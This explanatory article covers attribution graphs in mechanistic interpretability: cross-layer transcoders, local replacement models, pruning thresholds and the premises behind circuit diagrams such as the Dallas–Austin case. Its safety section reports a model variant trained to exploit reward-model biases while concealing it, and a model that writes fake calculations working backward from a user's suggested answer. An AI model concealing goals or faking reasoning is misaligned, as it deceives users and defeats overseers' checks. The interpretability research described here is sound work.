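# Pruning, grouping and labeling in attribution graphs: how they change what a circuit diagram says about a language model

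## How an attribution graph is computed

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, internal signals that often correspond to a describable concept, and the model's candidate next words. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the present form of the method in *Circuit Tracing*, building on earlier work by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues. They applied it to an 18-layer research model, 18L, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic has since replaced. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then implemented the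 method in an open library, *circuit-tracer*, which works with several open model families. The largest model it supports is a Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters.

Even a short prompt can produce a raw graph with millions of arrows, which is too large to read. Software therefore deletes most of the graph, and a researcher groups and names the remaining signals. Readers of a paper see a drawing of the result. How these steps change the account of the model depends on the raw graph, which is already an approximation of the model with known gaps.

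### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from this total and adds its output to it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can in principle separate it into the contributions of the embedding and each layer.

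Each layer has two components. The attention component moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head does two separable jobs. First it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much a position draws on itself and on each earlier position. It computes these weights by matching a "query" from the receiving position against a "key" from each position it might draw on. Then it copies a transformed version of the content at those positions, in proportion to the weights. Researchers call the first job the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

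The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within one position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and writes the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Normalization steps rescale the stream before it enters a component.

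### Transcoder features

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from seeing one fire, even though neurons are the units the model already computes with. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer using parts that are easier to interpret. It takes the same input as the MLP and approximates its output through a very large set of units, called features, only a few of which may be active on any one token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it is active.

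The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues covers all the MLP layers at once. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true MLP output there. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

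where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features that keeps them sparse.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the graph by letting each feature write to many layers. Models often amplify the same piece of information layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer records every repetition. On an analogy prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

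Researchers disagree about how much neurons need replacing. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons with their weaker activations set to zero did clearly worse than the features the team had trained, on both error and interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got the same result on Gemma 3 4B until they trained one extra linear map on the output of the pruned neurons. With this map, the neurons predicted next-token probabilities closer to the real model's than the transcoders did, but they still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately.

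They also found that many transcoder features essentially duplicate single neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, features whose encoder and decoder both align with a single neuron account for around half of all feature activations in late layers. Transcoders still do better on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did. A late-layer feature in a graph may therefore be a neuron in the model, or a learned direction with a much looser connection to anything in the model.

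### The replacement model and its error

The replacement model is the underlying model with all MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's reconstructions and the attention layers unchanged. It can be run like any other language model. For the largest CLT on 18L, with 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model picked the same next token as the underlying model on about 50% of prompts. To make the prompts informative, they used random pretraining-style text, restricted to tokens that the underlying model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many near-certain tokens.

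The choice of prompts matters when interpreting newer, higher agreement rates. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacement models for four sizes of Qwen-3, built from per-layer transcoders, agree with the originals on 97 to 99% of prompts. The prompts all follow fixed templates, and the models were compared at a single position in each. At one of the three stages studied, the next token can only be the start of one of four commands. The results show that the replacement models are adequate for this task, but provide very little evidence about free text.

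Some of the 50% shortfall comes from compounding errors. Researchers train a CLT on the underlying model's clean residual stream, but in the replacement model each layer receives a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes clean-input tests from error-propagating tests, and notes that a reconstruction faithful to every MLP's mechanism would score about the same on both.

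Reconstruction error is measured at each layer using the model's own activations, so errors do not compound across layers. The 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on 18L left a normalized error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, left 21.7%, with 235 active. Open CLTs from 2026 have similar or somewhat higher error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one on Qwen3-8B-Base that leaves 27.07% of the variance unexplained at 360 active features per token. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports 70 to 80% explained variance for two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The groups used different text and may not have normalized the error in the same way, so I would not read much into differences of a few percentage points.

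The unexplained share varies widely by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, it was 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the CLT shift features toward the harder layers lowered their unexplained share by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. In the fits by Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features lowers the error by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times larger.

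### The local replacement model

A stand-in that picks a different token half the time on the harder cases cannot explain why the real model picked the one it did. For each prompt, therefore, researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the underlying model once on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and all its MLP outputs. They then hold the patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values. At every layer and token position they also add an error term, which is whatever the CLT got wrong there:

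$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

The corrected model matches the underlying model exactly on this prompt. Both start from the same embeddings, so the CLT receives the true input at the first layer, and its reconstruction plus the error term equals the true MLP output by definition. Attention copies the same content in the same recorded proportions. The stream that reaches the second layer is therefore identical in both models, and the same reasoning applies at each later layer up to the logits.

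That argument would hold even for a CLT whose features were noise, though the error terms would be larger. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at $x=3$ gives the correct value of 9 there, but it gives 15 at $x=4$, where the true value is 16.

If anything, the comparison to a tangent is too favorable, because a tangent has the right slope at its own point, while the error term guarantees only the right value. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the slopes agree by comparing the matrix of first derivatives of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder. Most of the agreement came from the features that match single neurons. In late layers, the pruned neurons matched or beat the full transcoder with no extra training. The study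 used per-layer transcoders, so the result may not hold for CLTs.

The collapse that shortens CLT graphs also gives them a causal structure that the underlying model lacks. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained has on average 0.90 active features in the last of its 36 layers, partly because features from earlier layers write the last layer's output in advance, whereas the real MLP at layer 36 computes that output from the residual stream at that layer. We can only tell how much such differences matter by perturbing both the CLT and the underlying model and comparing the effects.

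### Nodes and edges

The graph represents the local replacement model. Each token of the prompt has an embedding node. Each feature has a node for every position at which it is active, so a feature active on two tokens appears twice. Each error term also has a node, as does each likely next token. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes the most probable next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten.

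Holding attention patterns and denominators fixed has a purpose beyond exactness. Once they are constants, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, and everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. To find the virtual weight, take the vectors that $s$ writes at each layer from its own up to the one before $t$, carry them forward to the layer and position of $t$, and measure how far the result points along the encoder vector of $t$:

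$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}$$

The matrix $J$ carries a vector from one place in the model to another by summing over every path between them. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's attention weight and its OV matrix.

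The edges into a feature add up to its input. The stream that $t$ reads is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and error terms, each carried forward linearly. Taking the inner product with the encoder vector of $t$ splits that sum term by term, so the input before the threshold, $h_t$, is

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

with embedding and error nodes entering through their own vectors, as if their activation were 1. (An encoder with a bias term adds a constant.) Some invented numbers may help. Suppose one source has activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, a second has activation 3 and virtual weight −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.9. The edges are 2.0, −0.6 and 0.9, and $h_t$ is 2.3. With a threshold of 1.5 the target is active at 2.3. Without the error node its input would be 1.4 and it would be silent, although both explained edges would look just the same in a drawing.

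In a running example from *Circuit Tracing*, 18L completes the acronym of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, by writing "DAG" after the opening "(N". A feature active on the word "Digital" has an edge to a feature at the end of the prompt that promotes a D. Because that edge crosses positions, attention heads carry all of it, and its size depends on where they attended on this prompt. The part of a virtual weight that runs only along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, but the attention part varies, so an edge in a graph describes one run of the model.

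Software computes the edges by running one backward pass from each target through the underlying model, with the nonlinear parts held constant. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, which is on the order of a hundred per token. Mao and colleagues needed about four minutes per prompt for Qwen-3 8B. To save time, researchers often work outward from the output and stop at a limit, which is 7,500 feature nodes by default in *circuit-tracer* and was 4,096 for Mao and colleagues. This limit can exclude some features while the graph is still being built.

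### What the graph leaves out

The graph's largest omission is why each attention head looked where it did. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows only what each head copied. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly helps steer attention, which the graph's edges do not capture.

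In other cases, the omitted part is the whole explanation. When a prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier research on much smaller models had explained this behavior, called induction, in which an attention head finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats the token that followed it. The attribution graph has an edge from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show the match on "Aunt" that made the head attend to "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. The authors write that they found many such prompts, on which their graphs are essentially useless, and that their case studies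 are ones where attention was not the crux, so the published graphs are to that extent a favorable sample.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) revisited the same two prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before the model turns attention scores into a pattern, each score is a product of terms from the residual streams at the query and key positions. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. The researchers compute these contributions and how much each head contributed to each edge. For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found heads that respond to names in general and, separately, to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side in roughly 3 to 10% of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.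 For the war question, they found heads that tend to attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Steering that feature on the different options supported this account.

To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream at each layer as features but don't model the MLP's computation. Effects through the MLPs are then not linear, so the sum of edges derived above no longer holds. The method also explains attention scores one position at a time, although a head's final pattern depends on competition between positions. The researchers have no automatic way to find the important cases where one feature kept a head from attending to a position.

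Others have tried to make attention itself interpretable. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both attention and MLPs with sparse parts and recovered an induction circuit in a model with only two layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to split the query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting what individual heads do. Standard transcoder graphs still don't explain attention. Draye and colleagues list it among their future work, and Mao and colleagues hold it fixed by design.

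An attribution graph also omits inactive features, though sometimes the cause of an output is that a feature did not fire. For example, features for well-known people suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about someone, rightly or wrongly, one needs to know what suppressed these "can't answer" features, but they are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and looking for features active in one but not the other. This works when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters, but nobody has a general way to pick the relevant inactive features out of tens of millions.

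Error nodes feed into other nodes and receive nothing, so any path traced back to one ends there. In the Qwen graphs of Zhuo and colleagues, paths that begin at error nodes carry about 38% of the total weight that reaches the output, averaged over 100 prompts. On some prompts they carry nearly all of it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled capitals and spelling, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is probably because the text was unlike the cross-layer transcoder's training data. Prompts that people write to get around refusals will often be just as unusual.

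## From a graph to a claim about the model's behavior

One much-studied diagram describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, concluded that the model does some of both.

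### The Dallas narrative

The diagram shows six groups of features between the prompt and the answer. Researchers call each group a supernode and treat it as one unit. The groups named "capital", "state" and "Dallas" respond to words in the prompt, while the "Texas" group stands for something not mentioned in the prompt. The "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups are named for the words they push the model to produce.

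Lindsey and colleagues interpret the diagram as showing that the Dallas features, with some help from the state features, activate the Texas features, while the capital features activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

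This account contains, or invites, several claims that need different kinds of support:

- Certain parts exist. Some features are active on this prompt and belong together as a Texas group.
- Each part represents something. The Texas features stand for the state, and not for, say, large cities in the South.
- Some parts drive others. Dallas activates Texas, and Texas promotes Austin.
- The route through Texas is the main one.
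- The model answers questions of this kind in this way.

Software can list the active features and compute the edges between them, but deciding what a feature represents takes judgment. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the researchers counted it as "Texas" because the legal side seemed irrelevant here. The drawing also makes the claim about the main route look better supported than it is. Lindsey and colleagues write that the decision to say Austin "hinges on" the chain of steps, but they don't report how much of the score comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

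The paper makes the last claim more strongly in one place than in another. Its introduction says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" takes several reasoning steps in its head. A little later, the paper calls its case studies "existence proofs" and says its authors suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee it.

### Three scopes

The claim that Dallas features activate Texas features could be about the local replacement model on this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku on this prompt, or Claude 3.5 Haiku on other prompts.

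For the local replacement model, anyone with the graph can check the claim mostly by arithmetic, adding up the edges to see how much of the Texas features' input comes from Dallas. Only the grouping and the names are open to dispute. Lindsey and colleagues carefully limit their claim, writing that the graph indicates two-step reasoning in "the replacement model".

Testing whether Claude 3.5 Haiku itself does the same requires intervening on the model. The researchers suppressed each group in turn. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

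Claims about other prompts go even further beyond the graph. The researchers looked at a few, asking about the places containing Oakland, Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki, and each time found features for the matching state, province, country or empire. But they found these features by analyzing the new prompts. A reader of the Dallas diagram could expect a California group to exist, but couldn't tell which features would be in it.

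Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the goal of circuit research as finding interpretable units whose connections are valid on every input, and say their own work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

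Still, people usually want to know how a model handled one prompt so they can predict what it will do on others.

### Five premises

A reader of the Dallas diagram might conclude that the model will name the right capital whenever it has learned which state a city is in and what that state's capital is. This prediction can be tested. If the training text often places Lubbock in Texas but never mentions it near Austin, a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step should still answer "Austin" for Lubbock, while a model that has only memorized pairs of cities and capitals should not.

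Getting from the diagram to this prediction takes five premises.

| Short name | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Same route | On the original prompt, the local replacement model reaches the answer by the same steps as the underlying model. |
| Safe removal | The nodes and edges that pruning and drawing left out make no difference to the conclusion. |
| One unit | The members of a supernode act together, so that one box can stand for all of them. |
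| True label | The label correctly describes when the group is active and what it does. |
| Transfer | The same groups and connections operate on the new prompt. |

A claim that the diagram correctly describes the local replacement model relies on three premises: safe removal, one unit and true label. Extending the claim to the underlying model also requires same route, and extending it to other prompts also requires transfer. Each invented case below breaks one of these five premises while the other four hold.

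The same inference fails if Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. Researchers train the transcoder to use few features, so it might reproduce the model's MLP outputs with a Texas feature that it already needs for other text. The graph would then show an intermediate Texas step that the model never computes. The error terms make the replacement model match the original exactly on this prompt either way, so the match would not reveal the problem. On the Lubbock prompt, the original model would have no memorized pair to use and would answer wrongly.

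Something similar may happen with arithmetic. *The Circuits Research Landscape* cites evidence from other researchers that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show "lookup table" features that each cover a particular combination of inputs. The post attributes this difference to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

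Weak features may not be safe to remove, because their effects can add up. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to the score of "Austin", and a rival answer, "Houston", has 4. Forty weak features that respond to large cities together add another 2 points, bringing "Austin" to 5. Pruning deletes all forty because each has so little influence. Lubbock is not a large city, so these features are inactive on the Lubbock prompt. "Austin" then has only 3 points, and the model answers "Houston" even though every part of the diagram works as drawn.

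Now suppose that the Texas group contains two features. One responds to Texas place names, and the other responds to Texas government and is the only one that promotes "Austin". Both are active for Dallas. For Lubbock, only the place-name feature is active, but strongly enough that the group still looks active. The analyst expects "Austin", but the feature that promotes it is off. The label "Texas" is accurate for both features, but the analyst was wrong to treat them as one unit.

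A label can be wrong even when the group is uniform. Suppose the features labeled "Texas" respond to the whole southern plains, but the texts the analyst read to name them all happened to be about Texas. On a prompt about Tulsa, Oklahoma, the same features become active and have the same effects as before. The model answers "Austin", which the analyst would not have expected from the label.

A diagram that perfectly explains the Dallas prompt may still not apply to a prompt about another city. For the model to answer, attention heads have to carry information from the city's name to the end of the prompt. If these heads attend strongly to "Dallas" because it is a famous city but hardly attend to "Lubbock", the Texas information will not reach the end of the Lubbock prompt. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so an analyst could not foresee this failure from it.

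Transfer is also harder to define than the other premises. The Texas group would normally be inactive on a prompt about Chicago, so "the same groups" has to mean counterparts that play the same role, and someone has to decide what counts as a counterpart. Ameisen and colleagues note that supernodes make it hard to study how well mechanisms generalize, because different members of a category may be active on different prompts.

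If a premise fails, the prediction can still come true, but the argument for it no longer holds. For example, the model may have memorized Lubbock's pair as well, and then it answers correctly for a reason that the diagram doesn't contain. The argument can also be weak when each premise looks fairly safe. If each of the five premises had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, since a bad label tends to go with a bad grouping, so the true figure could be higher.

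### Hypothesis or evidence

A false premise wastes an experiment when people use the diagram to choose experiments, but it leads them to a false belief when they treat the diagram as evidence about the model.

The people who make attribution graphs present them as sources of hypotheses about the underlying model. Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs this way and test the hypotheses by intervening on the model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* takes the same position, as do Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They automated the grouping step and found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 Dallas-style prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

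The best argument for this use is that researchers sometimes find things in the graphs that they would not have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model mostly ended the line with "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so even this well-supported hypothesis isn't a general rule about how the model writes verse.

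Attribution graphs can fail as a source of hypotheses because pruning may delete a route before researchers see it, so they won't know to test it. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample.

In practice, researchers also treat graphs as evidence. *The Circuits Research Landscape* says of the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, "Circuit tracing allows us to see that this intermediate hop was used". Anthropic announced its open-source tools with the claim that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally". Lin (2025) is more careful in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on the blog of Neuronpedia, which hosts many of these graphs. He writes that the result of steering the Texas and capital groups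 doesn't prove the hypothesis but is "pretty strong evidence", so he is relying on the steering rather than the diagram.

It is reasonable to give the graph itself some weight. The transcoder approximates the model across a wide range of text, so an edge is better evidence than a guess. Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether one feature's influence on another in the graph predicts the effect of switching off the first feature in the underlying model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly.

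That result supports treating a strong connection between two features as moderate evidence about the real model on that prompt. It is weaker evidence for a finished diagram, because the test compared individual features rather than hand-drawn boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior their drawings account for, since the drawings often leave out necessary but boring parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem.

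Someone who holds either view can still doubt that anyone will fully reverse engineer a large model. Lindsey and colleagues write that, apparently, only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and that they do not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Jack Lindsey list other ways to generate hypotheses, including tracing an output back to the training examples responsible for it, reading large amounts of a model's written reasoning, and trying many well-chosen prompts.

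On this view, a diagram is worth making only if it offers something that easier methods don't. For the Dallas prediction, the obvious alternative is to ask the model about a hundred small towns. That tests the prediction directly and needs none of the five premises, but we would learn less about why the model succeeds or fails, and so less about what it would do on questions of a different form.

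### Claims about safety

To judge whether its model is safe, a developer has to make claims about how the model behaves on prompts nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues explored whether attribution graphs could help, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a variant with a hidden goal.

Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained this variant to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and not to mention doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active on all 100 short messages they tried in chat format, but on only one when they presented the same messages as plain text. They inferred that the concept had become part of how the model represents the assistant character. This claim about many prompts rests on counting where the feature was active across the 200 texts, which involved no pruning, grouping or drawing.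 The graphs linked the bias features to particular answers. For example, the model tended to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about the task itself, and suppressing these features cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%.

Another answer by the same variant shows why removing weak paths may not be safe. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". In the graph, the path from the bias features to this answer was weak, and several paths from general cooking features were stronger. Yet when the researchers steered the bias features negatively, the answer changed to "vegetables". Negative steering pushes features below zero, which is a bigger change than deleting them. The weak path therefore may not have decided the answer on its own, but it was clearly not safe to ignore.

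The researchers also tested whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the value of 5cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly. The graph suggested that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to find an intermediate value that fit, while writing as if it had done the calculation. The researchers then tested this account by changing the user's answer to 1, 2 and 3, and each time the model's reasoning arrived at the user's number. On an easier problem, where the graph showed a real calculation, the model kept to the correct answer. The graph therefore led to a correct prediction, although the new prompts differed from the original only in one number, and the researchers say they chose this case with a clear guess about what they would find.

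Lindsey and colleagues do not think the method is ready for real safety audits. They write that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would probably give only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that it is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem. Finding a dangerous mechanism on a single prompt can be informative even if it never appears anywhere else. But concluding that a model has no such mechanism because none appears in the diagrams requires safe removal to hold for everything the diagrams left out, and transfer to hold for every prompt that nobody traced.

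## Pruning the graph and choosing what to draw

Two rounds of deletion remove most of a raw graph before anyone sees the diagram. In the first, called pruning, software applies a fixed rule that removes the nodes and edges with the least effect on the output. In the second, a researcher chooses which of the remaining nodes to draw. These deletions are safe only if neither round removes anything that the conclusion depends on. Researchers have measured the losses from pruning fairly often, since anyone can rerun the rule with different settings, but they have rarely measured the losses from choosing what to draw.

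### How software ranks the nodes

Ameisen and colleagues rank each node by its influence, which takes into account every path from the node to the output. A node's direct edge to the output isn't enough to rank it, because many features affect the output only through other features. In the Dallas diagram, for example, the Dallas features matter partly because they activate the Texas features.

The calculation starts from the signed edges $A_{s \to t}$ of the attribution graph. The software drops the sign of each edge and divides the edge by the total size of all edges into the same target. The result is a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source:

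$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}$$

Each entry is the share of a target's input that comes from one source, so the shares in a row add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is the matrix of indirect influence,

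$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no path can go on forever. The closed form on the right lets the software compute it with one matrix inversion. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. When the graph includes several candidate next tokens, the software averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

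Suppose an output receives +6 from feature F and −4 from feature G. F receives 3 from a token and 1 from an error node, while G receives all its input from the same token. F then has an influence of 0.6 and G has an influence of 0.4. The token reaches the output through both features, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The error node reaches it only through F, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

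Taking absolute values keeps strong inhibitors near the top of the ranking. G lowers the output's score but still counts as two-thirds as influential as F. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero, in which G would have no influence and would be among the first nodes pruned. But absolute values also count canceling effects in full. Two features that contribute +5 and −5 to the same target both rank high, although their net effect on it is zero.

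### The two cuts

To prune nodes, the software ranks them by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined influence reaches 80% of the total for all nodes. It deletes the rest, along with their edges.

The software then prunes the edges of the smaller graph. It recomputes the shares and the influence, and scores each edge by multiplying the share it supplies to its target by the target's influence. For an edge into an output node, it uses the probability of that token in place of the influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. Because the shares are recomputed after the first cut, they add up to 1 for every node, so a feature that has just lost half its input looks fully explained at this stage.

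Keeping 80% of the influence does not mean keeping 80% of what produced the output. A path adds to the influence of every node along it, so the four nodes in the example above have a total influence of 2, even though there is only one output. The token and F make up 72.5% of that total, and adding G would bring it to 92.5%, so the rule would delete G even though it supplies 40% of the output's direct input. In a real graph with thousands of nodes, no single node matters this much, but Ameisen and colleagues say that one can read the thresholds as percentages only "very roughly speaking".

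They also call their thresholds arbitrary, since they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Later researchers have mostly kept the node threshold and changed the one for edges. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use 80% and 85%. Published graphs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore look quite different just because researchers chose different thresholds.

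With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though the reduction varies with prompt length. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. When the software builds only part of the graph for a long prompt, it uses influence to choose which nodes to trace next and counts those not yet traced as error nodes.

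### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged across the graph with each node weighted by its influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output carried by paths that start at the prompt's tokens and travel through features, rather than by paths that start at an error node.

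In the example with F and G, the output and G get no input from error nodes, and F gets a quarter of its input from one. Weighting the output by 1, G by 0.4 and F by 0.6 gives a completeness score of about 0.93. The replacement score is the token's influence, 0.85. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to paths that, traced back from the output, pass mostly through explained nodes before ending at an error node. These paths add nothing to the replacement score.

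For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 using their 10-million-feature CLT on 18L. The graphs they show beside these scores are pruned with the default settings. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

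The gap probably comes from the length of the paths. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 20% of the influence goes to error nodes at every step, the share that remains after 2.3 steps is $0.8^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. For the per-layer graph, a 22% loss at every step leaves $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. Both are close to the measured scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt. A claim about a chain of steps, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin, needs a good replacement score, because a graph can have high completeness and still lose most of its longer chains.

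More recent transcoders for open models have similar or higher scores. The Qwen graphs of Zhuo and colleagues have a replacement score of 0.62 (error nodes carry about 38% of the weight) and a completeness of 0.90, compared with 0.58 and 0.89 for per-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models are much smaller and the prompts were different, so the higher scores don't show that the transcoders are better.

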